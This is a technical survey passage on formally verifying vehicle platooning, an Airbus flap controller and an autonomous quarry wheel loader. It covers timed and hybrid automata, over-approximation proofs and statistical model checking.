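Suppose a vehicle wants to join in front of a platoon member X:

1. It sends the leader a request that names the place it wants.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length and nobody else is joining or leaving, the leader tells X to drop back.
3. When X reports that the gap is wide enough, the leader sends the new vehicle its agreement.
4. The new vehicle's human driver changes lane.
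5. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the vehicle approaches the one ahead.
6. When it is close enough, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
7. The leader tells X to close up and then confirms that the new vehicle has joined.

A vehicle that joins at the rear needs no gap. To leave, a member requests permission from the leader, waits for approval and drops back. Its agent then returns control of speed and steering to the driver, who changes lane.

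*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016, preprint) gives approximate distances. The gap in step 3 is 17 metres, "close enough" in step 6 means under 20 metres, and the normal spacing is 5 metres. A vehicle that moves into the gap is therefore already close enough, and the agent has a separate plan for this case that switches on speed and steering control together.

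These steps can be unsafe even when they happen in the right order. If the new vehicle fails to report in time, the leader tells X to close the gap. A driver who hesitates and changes lane just then would steer into a shrinking space. The assumption □(A change_lane → ◇B changed_lane) does not exclude this, because "eventually" has no deadline. The procedure needs a deadline after which the driver must not change lane.

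### Adding clocks

UPPAAL checks networks of timed automata, which Alur and Dill (1994) introduced in *A theory of timed automata*. In the platoon model, a lane change takes between 15 and 25 seconds. When the vehicle's automaton receives the order, it sets a clock c to zero and enters a mode with the invariant c ≤ 25. The jump that reports success requires c ≥ 15.

A clock has uncountably many possible values, but most differences between them don't affect which jumps can follow. If the automaton compares c only with 15 and 25, then c = 3 and c = 4 allow the same future jumps in the same order. With several clocks, which one reaches its next whole number first also matters. Grouping clock values by these facts gives finitely many classes, so an algorithm can always decide whether some run reaches a given mode. The number of classes grows quickly with the number of clocks.

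### One proof from two models

Kamali and colleagues divide a platoon of two vehicles into the agent programs A₁ and A₂, the communication system C, and V₁ and V₂, which stand for the vehicles with their drivers and surroundings. The whole system is

S = V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂,

where ∥ means that the parts run side by side and exchange messages. V₁, V₂ and C are timed automata. Removing their clocks gives V₁′, V₂′ and C′. Removing the agents' beliefs and intentions, but keeping their inputs and outputs, gives A₁′ and A₂′. If φₐ is a requirement on the agents' beliefs and actions and φₜ is a requirement on timing, the main theorem is that S ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ, provided that

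- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ and V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ (checked in AJPF);
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ (checked in UPPAAL).

Removing time limits only adds runs, so V₁′, V₂′ and C′ are over-approximations, and φₐ transfers to the timed system. Each agent requirement concerns a single agent, so the results for the two agents can be combined. The argument for φₜ is that agents reason too fast to add delay, so simplifying them leaves the timing unchanged. The split also relies on no requirement mixing agent reasoning with timing, as "the agent believes that it will finish within five seconds" would.

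The preprint calls this argument a proof, but the article's term, "proof sketch", is more accurate. The argument assumes that V₁′, V₂′ and C′ allow everything the real vehicles and messages can do, and that A₁′ and A₂′ have the same inputs and outputs as the agent programs. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the team built the models.

A second theorem covers the opposite direction for timing. If S satisfies φₜ, so does the version with simplified agents. Simplifying the agents therefore cannot cause a false alarm in UPPAAL, though AJPF can still produce false alarms.

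### Plausible inputs instead of random ones

The agent has 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions and messages. Checking it with random percepts and messages, as in the search-and-rescue example, was infeasible. Kamali and colleagues therefore wrote environment automata that supply only inputs that could plausibly occur. They acknowledge that the result does not cover inputs that are completely unanticipated. With these automata, AJPF needed about 20 minutes, although the preprint and the article's conclusion give 12 hours.

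One property they verified is, slightly simplified,

□(G join → (¬A change_lane W B agreement)).

The operator W means "unless": the left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. An agent that wants to join therefore does not order a lane change before it believes the leader has agreed. For brevity, they state most of the other safety properties in a different form, such as

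□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) → □¬A change_lane.

If the agreement never comes, the agent never orders a lane change. On its own, this formula permits an agent to change lane first and receive the agreement later, because the condition that the agreement never comes is then false. A sufficiently open environment rules this out. The agent cannot know whether the agreement will come, so if it ever acted early, AJPF would also find a run in which the agreement never came, and the formula would fail. An environment model that always delivered the agreement would make the formula true of any agent.

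Other verified properties of the shorter form are that the agent never switches on automatic speed control unless there is an agreement and the lane change is complete, and never switches on automatic steering unless it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. A liveness property is also verified, namely that if the leader eventually agrees to every request, the agent eventually orders the lane change.

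The first environment model returned success after every order to change lane, so AJPF did not reveal that the agent had no plans for a failed lane change. Simulation did, and the team then corrected both the environment model and the agent. In the satellite example, by contrast, a random environment had exposed missing plans that testing overlooked.

The simulations used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with vehicle controllers written in MATLAB. The team also tried the joining procedure on three small Jaguar rovers. The University of Liverpool reports on its demonstration page that the third rover joined a platoon of a leader and one follower. The agent code was the same code that AJPF had checked.

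None of the models includes lost messages. The platoon should dissolve if communication fails. If communication is only delayed, the vehicles should keep a safe formation until it recovers. The verified agent can do neither, and adding the two procedures enlarged the state space so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

### From 1,396 states to 29

Kamali and colleagues derived the simplified agent from the graph of 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions that AJPF builds as it explores the program. They kept only 22 facts about inputs and outputs. An algorithm removed the 650 states in which none of these facts was true, connecting their predecessors directly to their successors. Merging states with the same facts and the same outgoing transitions left 174 states, and repeatedly applying two further rules reduced these to 34. The team then built the UPPAAL automaton by hand, with 29 locations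 (UPPAAL's term for modes), and added communication delays.

The article gives no proof that the algorithm preserves the agent's behaviour. If the program could loop forever through states without inputs or outputs, removing those states would also remove the loop, and the timed model would have no run in which the agent stops responding. The final step, which is done by hand, could introduce further differences.

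The timed model is fast to check. For a leader and three other vehicles, UPPAAL took less than three seconds to verify that:

- a vehicle receives permission to change lane only after the vehicle behind the gap has made room;
- a request for a place eventually leads that vehicle to make room;
- the gap closes again after the new vehicle has joined;
- a vehicle that completes joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and one that completes leaving takes between 30 and 50.

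The running time is low partly because the leader handles only one request at a time, which limits the possible orders of events.

The published time bounds do not match the durations in the text. A lane change is said to take 15 to 25 seconds, while changing a gap and approaching the vehicle ahead each take 5 to 15 seconds. Joining requires two gap changes, a lane change and an approach, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds. Leaving requires one gap change and a lane change, so it should take 20 to 40 seconds. The published bounds fit exactly if a gap change takes 15 to 25 seconds. Kamali and colleagues do not explain the difference. An engineer could correct the constants and repeat the check in seconds, but the durations in the text allow a join to take 40 seconds, which would violate the published property.

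### Space as a third model

In the 2017 model, a lane change can fail, but there is no other traffic that might cause the failure. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller that checks for room. Each vehicle has a reservation, which covers its length and the distance it needs to stop. A vehicle can also place a claim on a neighbouring lane, much as a driver signals before moving over.

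When the agent orders a lane change, the controller places a claim and checks whether it overlaps with another vehicle's claim or reservation. If the claim still overlaps after a fixed waiting time, the controller reports failure to the agent. Otherwise, the controller turns the claim into a reservation, so the vehicle holds space in both lanes while it steers across.

They check decisions, timing and space separately, simplifying the other two each time. The agent's model keeps only the order of the controller's messages. The timed model reduces the road to two rules: a potential collision can arise only while some vehicle has a claim, and it lasts for more than zero time. The spatial model keeps real-valued positions, vehicle lengths and braking distances, but no clocks.

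Two lemmas, again with proof sketches, justify transferring timing and spatial results to the full system. The agent receives the same message sequences as before, so Kamali, Linker and Fisher reused the earlier AJPF results. They used UPPAAL to check a leader and four vehicles, and found that the new controller causes no deadlock, that vehicles can still join and leave, and that the time bounds still hold. The running times barely changed.

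The results about deadlock and joining establish only that some run exists, so they do not transfer to a real road. In the timed model, a potential collision may clear at any moment, but on a crowded motorway a vehicle might never find room. The UPPAAL result therefore shows only that the controllers can complete the procedure if traffic leaves enough room.

The proof that reservations never overlap reuses an earlier one, written in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, that has two assumptions. Every vehicle must keep its distance from those ahead and behind, and no vehicle may turn a claim into a reservation while a potential collision exists. The new controller satisfies the second assumption because it checks for overlaps first, but all other traffic must follow the same rule.

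The first assumption is hard to reconcile with a tight platoon. If vehicles can brake at 8 m/s², as in the cruise control example, a 5-metre gap contains the full braking distance only below about 32 km/h. At motorway speeds, the reservations of neighbouring vehicles would always overlap. The condition Safe for cruise control allows shorter gaps because it also counts the distance the vehicle ahead needs to stop. A theorem about tight platoons would need to define reservations in a similar way.

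Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues simplify space further in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) by dividing the road into a grid. Their formula □@ᵤ Back v means that v is always in the cell directly behind u. They model-check platooning, overtaking and other scenarios on this grid, and propose that a planner could use the resulting sequences of positions. Time passes in numbered steps, so to express a deadline in seconds, someone must also decide how long a step lasts.

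### Where the time bounds come from

A timed automaton can sometimes replace continuous physics exactly. *Analysis of Non-Linear Probabilistic Hybrid Systems* (Assouramou and Desharnais, 2011) describes the conditions, which come from earlier work by Henzinger and others. Roughly, a continuous variable must start each new kind of motion from one of finitely many known values and then always rise or always fall along a fixed curve. The model may compare the variable only with constants, and no other variable's motion may depend on it.

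The heated room qualifies if it starts at exactly 21 °C with the heater off. The automaton can then wait for a clock to reach 10 ln(21/19) hours instead of waiting for the temperature to reach 19 °C, and the two models satisfy the same temporal properties. A car does not qualify, because its position depends on its speed and its driver or controller can change the acceleration at any moment.

For other systems, replacing the equations with upper and lower bounds on the rates of change gives an over-approximation. The platoon's time bounds work similarly. To widen a gap from 5 to 17 metres in 5 to 15 seconds, a vehicle must fall back at an average of 0.8 to 2.4 metres per second relative to the one ahead. UPPAAL cannot check whether the vehicle does so, because the model contains no distances or speeds. Kamali and colleagues take the bounds from an engineering analysis of the vehicle controllers,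 though a human driver performs the lane change.

Timed automata are a good compromise for the joining procedure because its deadlines and messages can interact in ways that are hard to check by hand, and UPPAAL checks all of these interactions in seconds. But the result would be the same if "enough space" meant half a metre, so collision safety still needs a proof about distances. The time bounds also need evidence from the actual vehicles on the roads where they will drive.

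In *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon*, Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues (2026) show how much the road can matter. They use a statistical version of UPPAAL, which estimates probabilities from random simulations. Its clocks can advance at rates given by equations, so a clock can represent a position or a speed. Their model has a leader and three followers, and includes engine torque and tyre slip on different surfaces.

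With a target distance of 15 metres on dry asphalt, none of 138 simulated 300-second drives had a collision. On ice, with torque limited to 300 newton-metres, only 459 of 1,271 drives were free of collisions. In one drive with a collision, a follower left the platoon, the vehicles behind it accelerated to catch up, and the last one hit the vehicle ahead when that vehicle slowed down. A limit of 100 newton-metres prevented collisions on ice at a target distance of 10 metres, but it made acceleration so weak that on dry asphalt with a 20-metre target, no drive kept the gaps within 10% of the target.

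Fixed bounds of 5 to 15 seconds for changing a gap could hardly cover all these conditions. However, the added physics means estimating results instead of checking them exhaustively, and the model omits most of the joining procedure. Followers join after 3, 6 and 9 seconds without asking the leader, communication is instantaneous and perfect, and a vehicle that leaves the platoon disappears from the lane.

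## An Airbus flap controller verified as a full hybrid automaton

The models with continuous motion described so far involve fairly simple decisions. The follower in the cruise control proof may choose any permitted acceleration, and the simulated vehicles on icy roads join their platoon without requesting permission. Dennis and colleagues consider this typical, because verification of hybrid automata scales badly as decision-making becomes more complex. A flap controller from Airbus is a good test of their claim. Flaps are panels on an aircraft's wings that give extra lift at low speed but can break if extended at high speed. In *Exact State Set Representations in the Verification of Linear Hybrid Systems*, Damm, Disch and colleagues (2007) checked the controller's fault handling and the motion of the flaps together in one hybrid automaton.

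### Which hybrid automata a computer can decide

To prove safety, a tool has to decide whether any run reaches an unsafe state. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied when this becomes impossible. They focused on rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate of change stays between constant bounds that depend on the mode. In their example, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve.

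An algorithm can decide reachability for a rectangular automaton if the automaton resets a variable to a value in a fixed interval whenever the bounds on that variable's rate change, and never compares two variables with different bounds. Henzinger and colleagues translate such an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, using roughly two clocks to track each variable's lowest and highest possible values.

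Most physical quantities violate the first condition. Turning a valve does not reset the water level, and a flap that stops halfway keeps its angle. Without that condition, the problem is undecidable even for a timed automaton with one added stopwatch, a clock that can pause and later continue from the same value. The angle of a flap that either moves at a constant rate or stands still is very similar to a stopwatch.

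The proof shows that these automata can imitate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can still run any program. Damm and colleagues mention a common way to store the counters, representing the number n as 1/2ⁿ, so that even a variable confined to the range from 0 to 1 can hold any of infinitely many counter values. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such automata could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

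A tool may still settle a particular case. Damm and colleagues expect their algorithm to terminate, in theory, on the great majority of problems from real applications. They consider the size of the calculations a much more serious obstacle.

### Why HyTech and PHAVer struggle with many modes

HyTech, from the 1990s, and its successor in spirit, PHAVer, analyse linear hybrid automata. In these automata, linear inequalities limit the rates of change in each mode, and the limits do not depend on the current values of the variables. Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella, in *Symbolic Analysis of Linear Hybrid Automata*, describe how such tools work. They store reachable states as pairs (v, P), where v is a mode and P is a polyhedron, a region of values bounded by flat surfaces. The search has four steps:

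1. Let time pass from the initial states, and put the resulting pairs on a waiting list.
2. Take a pair from the list. For each switch out of its mode, calculate the possible values after the switch, then let time pass in the new mode.
3. Discard a new pair if an earlier pair with the same mode already contains it. Otherwise, add it to the waiting list and to a record of all pairs found.
4. Stop when the waiting list is empty. The record then contains every reachable state.

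For a polyhedron P of starting values and a polyhedron Q of possible rates, letting time pass produces the set

{p + tq : p ∈ P, q ∈ Q, t ≥ 0},

of which the tool keeps the part that satisfies the mode's invariant. For linear hybrid automata, this calculation is exact. However, every return to a mode with new values can add another pair, so one mode may appear on the list many times.

The mode also has to represent every discrete fact that the controller stores. For example, if a controller has 20 yes-or-no fault flags, they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the tool treats each reachable one as a separate mode, even if the flaps can only extend, retract or stand still.

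Frehse and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude since HyTech, partly from faster geometry. In step 3, for example, a tool can first compare the smallest boxes that enclose two polyhedra. If the first box does not fit inside the second, the first polyhedron cannot fit inside the second either, and the tool can skip the slow exact test. Such improvements reduce the time needed to process each pair, but the tool still needs at least one pair for every reachable combination of flags.

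Damm and colleagues agree with Dennis and colleagues about these tools, writing that HyTech, PHAVer and two similar programs cannot handle realistic controllers. Tools for verifying computer hardware have the opposite problem, since they can handle enormous numbers of discrete states but not continuous motion.

### A controller that is mostly fault handling

According to Damm and colleagues, the parts of a transport system's controller that diagnose and tolerate faults are typically five to ten times as large as the core control algorithms, and often bring the number of discrete states to about a million. The flap controller extends and retracts the flaps, and intervenes when the load on them could become dangerous. It also monitors its own subsystems for lost hydraulic pressure, a broken transmission shaft and hardware failures. The model has three continuous variables and 2²⁰ discrete states.

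In *Verification of Linear Hybrid Systems with Large Discrete State Spaces*, Althaus, Beber and colleagues (2016) explain this kind of model with a much smaller flap controller. Its continuous variables are a clock and the flap angle. It has three modes, in which the flap extends at a fixed rate, retracts at the same rate or stands still. At regular intervals, the controller reads the pilot's lever, stores the selected position and chooses a mode.

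The model keeps the stored lever position in a discrete variable separate from the mode, and only the mode determines how the continuous variables change. Between two periods of continuous change, the controller can take a series of discrete steps that take no time. The conditions on these steps can combine Boolean variables and linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". This removes one of Dennis and colleagues' objections to linear hybrid automata, that a programmer has to split a complex condition across a chain of modes.

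### A formula in place of a list

Damm and colleagues store a whole set of states as one formula. It takes the form of a circuit of "and" gates and inverters, whose inputs are the Boolean variables and one extra variable for each linear inequality. For example, the formula

angle ≤ 10 ∨ (speed ≤ 200 ∧ ¬fault)

describes a set of states in a controller with 20 flags, of which only "fault" matters here. The same short formula covers all 1,048,576 combinations of flags, and the tool never has to list them.

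The search runs backwards, starting with the set of states that satisfy the safety property and repeatedly removing those from which one step can leave the set. If it removes an initial state, the property is false. If no more states can be removed and all the initial states remain, the property is proved.

Discrete steps are easy to reverse. If a step adds 1 to x, and x ≤ 5 must hold afterwards, then x + 1 ≤ 5 must hold before it. Continuous motion is harder, because the system has to stay in the set at every moment until the controller next acts. Let c be the current values, v their rates of change, φ the set and β the condition under which the controller acts. Leaving out the model's overall limits on its variables, the requirement is

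∀λ ≥ 0: φ(c + λv) ∨ ∃λ′ (0 ≤ λ′ < λ ∧ β(c + λ′v)).

In words, at every later time λ, either the system is still in the set or the controller has already acted.

To continue, the tool must rewrite this as a formula without λ and λ′. Suppose that an aircraft accelerates by 2 knots per second, its speed s must not exceed 200 knots, and the controller acts when a clock k reaches half a second. The truth of the requirement can change only when the speed reaches 200 or the clock reaches 0.5, so the tool needs to check only a few points in time. The critical one is just as the controller acts, which gives

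s + 2(0.5 − k) ≤ 200, or s − 2k ≤ 199.

An aircraft at 199.5 knots is therefore safe if the clock is at 0.4, but not if it has just restarted.

This calculation has produced a new inequality that relates speed to the clock. In general, eliminating a time variable can make the formula quadratically longer. The tool has to do this repeatedly, so the formulas would soon become unmanageable without some way to shorten them.

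Damm and colleagues shorten them by removing redundant inequalities. An inequality is redundant if the remaining ones are enough to describe the same set. In

speed ≤ 200 ∨ (speed > 200 ∧ speed ≤ 220),

the boundary at 200 is redundant, because the formula just means speed ≤ 220. To test an inequality, one can look for two states that agree on all the Boolean variables and all the other inequalities, but of which only one belongs to the set. If no such pair exists, the inequality can go. The search for a pair is a job for an SMT solver, a program that combines Boolean reasoning with arithmetic. The tool also merges parts of the circuit that describe the same set. It tries cheap tests for this first, such as evaluating both parts at sample points, and calls the solver only when they leave the question open.

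With these methods, Damm and colleagues proved that the aircraft's speed never exceeds the limit for the current flap position by more than 7 knots. The proof does not show that the speed stays below the limit itself. It took 888.6 seconds of processor time.

By comparison, AJPF took over an hour to explore 16,609 states of the satellite program. But 16,609 is the number of states AJPF visited while running the program, whereas 2²⁰ is the number of combinations the controller's discrete variables can represent.

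### What a model with fixed time steps misses

A simpler way to include motion is to divide time into fixed steps and calculate the state only at the end of each. Damm and colleagues compared this with continuous time on a simpler version of the controller:

| Treatment of time | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Steps of 400 ms | 5.4 s |
| Steps of 100 ms | 763.8 s |
| Steps of 50 ms | 22,497 s |
| Continuous | 27.7 s |

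Halving the step from 100 to 50 milliseconds made the check 29 times slower, bringing it to more than six hours. Ten seconds of flight take 25 steps at 400 milliseconds but 200 at 50, and each step can add inequalities to the formula. The continuous method covers a whole period of motion in one calculation. In this experiment, the more detailed model was therefore much faster to check than a fine-grained approximation of it.

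Only the coarsest time steps were faster to verify than continuous time, and they are also the most likely to miss a violation. Suppose the speed must stay at or below 200 knots while the flap angle is above 10 degrees. An aircraft at 199.5 knots, with its flaps at 10.5 degrees, accelerates by 3 knots per second while the flaps retract by 2 degrees per second. After 400 milliseconds, it is flying at 200.7 knots with the flaps at 9.7 degrees, which is allowed. But it passed 200 knots after 167 milliseconds, and the flaps did not reach 10 degrees until 250 milliseconds, so it broke the rule for 83 milliseconds.

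The model with 400-millisecond steps contains no state from that interval, so it satisfies the rule. Checking a model with 100-millisecond steps would reveal the violation at 200 milliseconds but could miss a shorter one. Neither model is an over-approximation in the sense of the transfer theorem, because the real aircraft can reach states between samples that no state of the model matches. The satellite models had a similar gap, because percepts could change only when the agent acted.

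An engineer can repair this with a safety margin. In the example, the speed changes by at most 1.2 knots and the angle by at most 0.8 degrees during a 400-millisecond step. If every sampled state is further from the forbidden region than these amounts, the aircraft cannot enter the region between samples. This guarantee holds only if the sampled states are the aircraft's true states at those times. If the real controller can switch modes between samples, the model may follow a different path from the aircraft's.

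### Up to 2²⁷¹ discrete states

Several members of the team continued to improve the tool. *Exact and fully symbolic verification of linear hybrid automata*, the 2012 journal version of the work, adds a way to simplify formulas by ignoring states that earlier steps have already dealt with, and reports advantages over PHAVer in experiments. By 2016 the tool was about 20 times faster than in previously published results on similar models. Althaus and colleagues also let it run without the usual two-hour limit to see how large a model it could prove safe:

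| Model | Continuous variables | Discrete states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with 2 flaps and 20 slats | 23 | 2⁷¹ | about 27 hours |
| Dam with 6 turbines | 20 | 2¹⁹⁹ | over 3 days |
| Dam with 8 turbines | 9 | 2²⁷¹ | over 6 days |

(Slats are panels like flaps, but on the front edge of the wing.)

These results show that some hybrid automata can be verified even with 2²⁷¹ discrete states, far too many for any tool to list one at a time. But the number of states is a poor measure of how complex the decisions are. In the largest model, each turbine has a counter for how often it has been switched on or off since its last maintenance, and needs maintenance after 2²⁹ + 1 switches. Each counter takes 30 bits, so the eight counters account for 240 of the 271 bits needed to represent a state. A model with seven turbines and a threshold of three switches has much the same rules but only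 2⁴² states.

The aircraft model is also simpler than it looks. Each of its 22 flaps and slats can extend, retract or stand still, which gives 3²², or about 31 billion, combinations of modes. But Althaus and colleagues first proved in separate runs that all the flaps always have the same angle, as do all the slats, and gave the tool these facts. With them, the 23 continuous variables describe only a speed, one flap angle and one slat angle.

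The ordinary benchmarks show more directly that the discrete state count does not determine the difficulty. With one fixed choice of settings, the tool took:

| Model | Continuous variables | Discrete states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam with 4 turbines | 5 | 2²⁴ | 67 s |
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 2⁵ | 823 s |
| Flap controller with 10 lever positions | 2 | 2¹¹ | 1,242 s |

The bouncing ball model has no decision logic, yet it took 12 times as long to verify as the dam model, which has half a million times as many discrete states. Verification time depends on the number of inequalities needed to describe the reachable regions. Complex decisions therefore add much time only when they interact with the motion in many different ways.

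Running times are also hard to predict. With two flaps and two slats, one combination of settings took about 75 minutes. Adding an optimisation meant to avoid repeated work increased this to over 21 hours. Althaus and colleagues cannot yet say which kinds of model suit which settings.

Although the verification problem is undecidable, the tool will eventually find any violation that exists if the controller stays in each mode for some minimum time and takes at most a fixed number of discrete steps between periods of motion. Both assumptions are reasonable for industrial software, which has deadlines to meet. On a safe system, the tool may still run forever.

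### Motion, assumptions and program code

The tool's most important restriction is that, in each mode, a variable's rate of change must be constant or lie between fixed linear limits. This is enough to model a motor that moves a flap at a steady speed, but not even two cars on a straight road, because the gap between them changes at a rate that depends on their speeds.

Althaus and colleagues nevertheless checked such a car for collisions. Its controller's priorities are, in order, to avoid a collision, keep a certain distance from the car ahead, and drive at a target speed. They divided the possible speeds into ranges, each with its own mode and its own limits on how fast the gap can change. The check took 154 seconds with 5 ranges, 768 with 11, and 6,633 with 21. The limits over-approximate the real motion, and wide ranges can cause false alarms. More realistic physics therefore requires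 more modes, and here the checking time rises steeply as modes are added.

This car controller has goals as well as safety rules, like the Gwendolen agent for cruise control. One tool checked its decisions and the distances together, so nobody had to assume that a percept called "safe" was correct. The tradeoff was that the controller was much simpler than a BDI agent with many plans, and the tool approximated the motion, whereas KeYmaera had used the exact equations.

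These models contain assumptions that are easy to overlook. Each model has a "global constraint", which usually sets upper and lower bounds on the continuous variables, and the tool ignores every run that violates it. If an engineer used it to limit the aircraft's speed to 180 knots, the model would satisfy any speed limit above 180, however bad the controller was. The constraint can also limit the total time, in which case the proof covers only that period. The user can also supply facts, such as the equality of the flaps, and the tool's answer is invalid if any of them is false.

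In one family of models, a car on a minor road waits to cross a major one. A controller that never let the car go would avoid all collisions, so a safety proof could hold only because the car never crosses. Althaus and colleagues therefore also checked a property that should fail, and its counterexample shows that the car can enter the intersection. They had not yet run such checks on their largest models.

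The other main restriction is that the tool verifies a model of the controller, whereas AJPF runs the agent's actual code. In principle, a compiler could turn agent programs into hybrid automata. Dennis and colleagues mentioned such compilers for Lustre and Quartz, two languages for programs that run in regular, synchronised steps, but knew of none for agents. A BDI agent would be awkward to translate because it adds and removes beliefs and goals as it runs, while a hybrid automaton has a fixed set of variables.

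The flap results therefore weaken the argument for a coarse model based on how poorly hybrid tools scale. Dennis and colleagues were right that HyTech and PHAVer scale poorly, but a different way of storing states overcomes much of that difficulty. The results do not affect their other reason for using a coarse model, which is that they want to verify the implemented program.

### Over-approximation inside hybrid tools

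Users of hybrid tools also replace parts of a system with coarser models. Dennis and colleagues describe a method that Frehse, Han and Krogh developed for PHAVer in 2004. It applies to a system that consists of several automata running side by side, such as a physical process P and a software controller C. Suppose that Ĉ is a simpler over-approximation of C. Then

if P ∥ Ĉ ⊨ φ, then P ∥ C ⊨ φ

for a safety property φ. One can also keep the controller in full and replace the physical process with a simpler P̂. Frehse, Han and Krogh show how to combine the results of such checks into a proof about the original system. In their experiments, several small checks were more efficient than one large one.

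This method can also produce false alarms. Dennis and colleagues call the basic idea "substantially similar" to their own, except that in PHAVer P and C are both hybrid automata and the aim is to prove properties of the whole system.

The 2016 flap tool can also over-approximate, replacing complicated sets of states with simpler, larger ones and correcting them when a false alarm occurs. This made most of the benchmarks faster, but one version of the intersection model took 988 seconds with exact sets and exceeded two hours when the tool simplified all modes together.

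### What current tools handle

Since 2017, developers have compared their tools in an annual friendly competition, which Abate, Althoff and colleagues describe in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. The competition has separate categories for different kinds of motion, and its reports do not rank the tools.

The ARCH-COMP category closest to the flap controller is for systems whose rates of change are constant in each mode. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers four tools (BACH, SAT-Reach, StochasticBarrier.jl and XSpeed) and eleven benchmark problems, up from three tools and nine problems in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). PHAVer and a variant, PHAVerLite, were among the five tools that Bu, Frehse and colleagues covered in their *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, but neither is among the tools in the 2025 or 2026 reports.

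This category also includes bounded model checking, which BACH uses. A bounded model checker examines only runs with up to a fixed number of switches. It is good at finding violations, but if it finds none, a run with more switches may still be unsafe, whereas the flap controller's proof covers runs with any number of switches.

Two other categories allow more realistic motion. In 2026, CORA and JuliaReach took part in the category for linear differential equations, which had eight problems. These equations can describe a heated room, whose rate of cooling depends on its temperature. Six tools, including KeYmaera X, took part in the category for nonlinear equations, which had seven problems. Only two of those seven involve hybrid behaviour, and the rest have only continuous motion.

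The tool that verified the flap controller was not entered in any of these three categories in 2026, so the competition provides no direct comparison. An engineer who needs both realistic equations and a million combinations of faults would still have to simplify one of them or split the proof, as in the cruise control example.

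## Quarry vehicles checked by random simulation and by over-approximation

The tool that verified the flap controller requires rates of change to stay within fixed linear limits. This restriction suits steered vehicles poorly, because a vehicle's speed along each axis depends on the sine or cosine of its heading. Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden faced this problem with construction vehicles that have to avoid moving obstacles. They tried keeping the detailed motion and sampling some of its runs, and they also tried replacing the motion with a coarser model and checking every run.

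### The loader and its obstacles

The vehicle is a driverless wheel loader that carries stones around a quarry and unloads them at crushers. It has to work in dust, rain, fog and darkness. According to *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Wheel Loader by Model Checking* (Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, 2018), the existing prototype had no collision avoidance. A quarry has no lanes or traffic lights, and a loader can stop and wait without holding up traffic, but people, animals and other machines may cross its path from any direction.

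The Theta* algorithm plans a route of straight segments around the obstacles on the map. For everything else, the loader uses the dipole flow field algorithm, which steers by imaginary forces. One field pulls the loader towards its planned route and pushes it away from fixed obstacles. The algorithm also treats each moving object as a magnet that points in the object's direction of travel and grows stronger with its speed. The magnetic forces should push the loader and moving obstacles apart.

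### Thirty-six random runs

Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote the loader's motion as hybrid automata with the equations

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω,

where v is the speed, θ the heading and ω the rate of turning. Its modes include accelerating, driving at constant speed and braking. The model also contains the loader's computer, in which three processes read the sensors, follow the route and calculate detours, each with its own execution time. The map measures 55 by 55 units and has five fixed obstacles and two moving ones, and a third moving obstacle appears during the run. All three travel at one unit per second, either in the loader's direction or against it.

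The team analysed this model with UPPAAL SMC, the statistical version of UPPAAL. Statistical model checking simulates many independent runs, checks the property on each, and estimates the property's probability from the share of runs that satisfy it. When the automata allow a range of delays, the tool picks one uniformly at random.

For the property that the loader has no collision within 110 time units, the tool returned a probability between 0.9026 and 1, with 95% confidence, from 36 runs. (The confidence level describes the method: in at least 95% of repetitions, the interval it produces contains the true probability.) The lower limit shows that all 36 runs were free of collisions, since it is the value of p for which

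p³⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/36) ≈ 0.9026.

Thirty-six is also the smallest number of successful runs that makes this interval narrower than 0.1, which is presumably why the tool stopped there. The result is weak evidence of safety, because the interval is still consistent with a loader that crashes on 9% of its trips.

More runs give a sharper estimate. If p̂ is the share of N runs that satisfy the property and p is the true probability, the Hoeffding bound states that

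Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

For an estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and require the right side to be at most 0.05. This gives

N ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445 runs.

The number of runs needed does not depend on how many variables or modes the model has, which is the method's main attraction. But ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs.

If all 18,445 runs were free of collisions, the interval for the chance of a collision would run from 0 to 0.02%. More runs could narrow the interval, but never to zero. A collision that happens on one trip in 100,000 would not occur in 18,445 runs about 83% of the time. In a quarry with 1,000 trips a day, it would happen every 100 days on average.

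Splitting methods can find rare events faster than plain simulation. They copy the runs that come closest to a collision, continue from there, and multiply the estimated probabilities of the successive stages. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* on stochastic models applies this to two automated cars that move into the same gap from opposite sides. One car can detect the other and turn back once they are close enough. For the three largest detection zones, plain simulation found no collisions and so gave a probability of zero, while splitting gave estimates from 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ down to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Zones only 7% apart in size gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 160.

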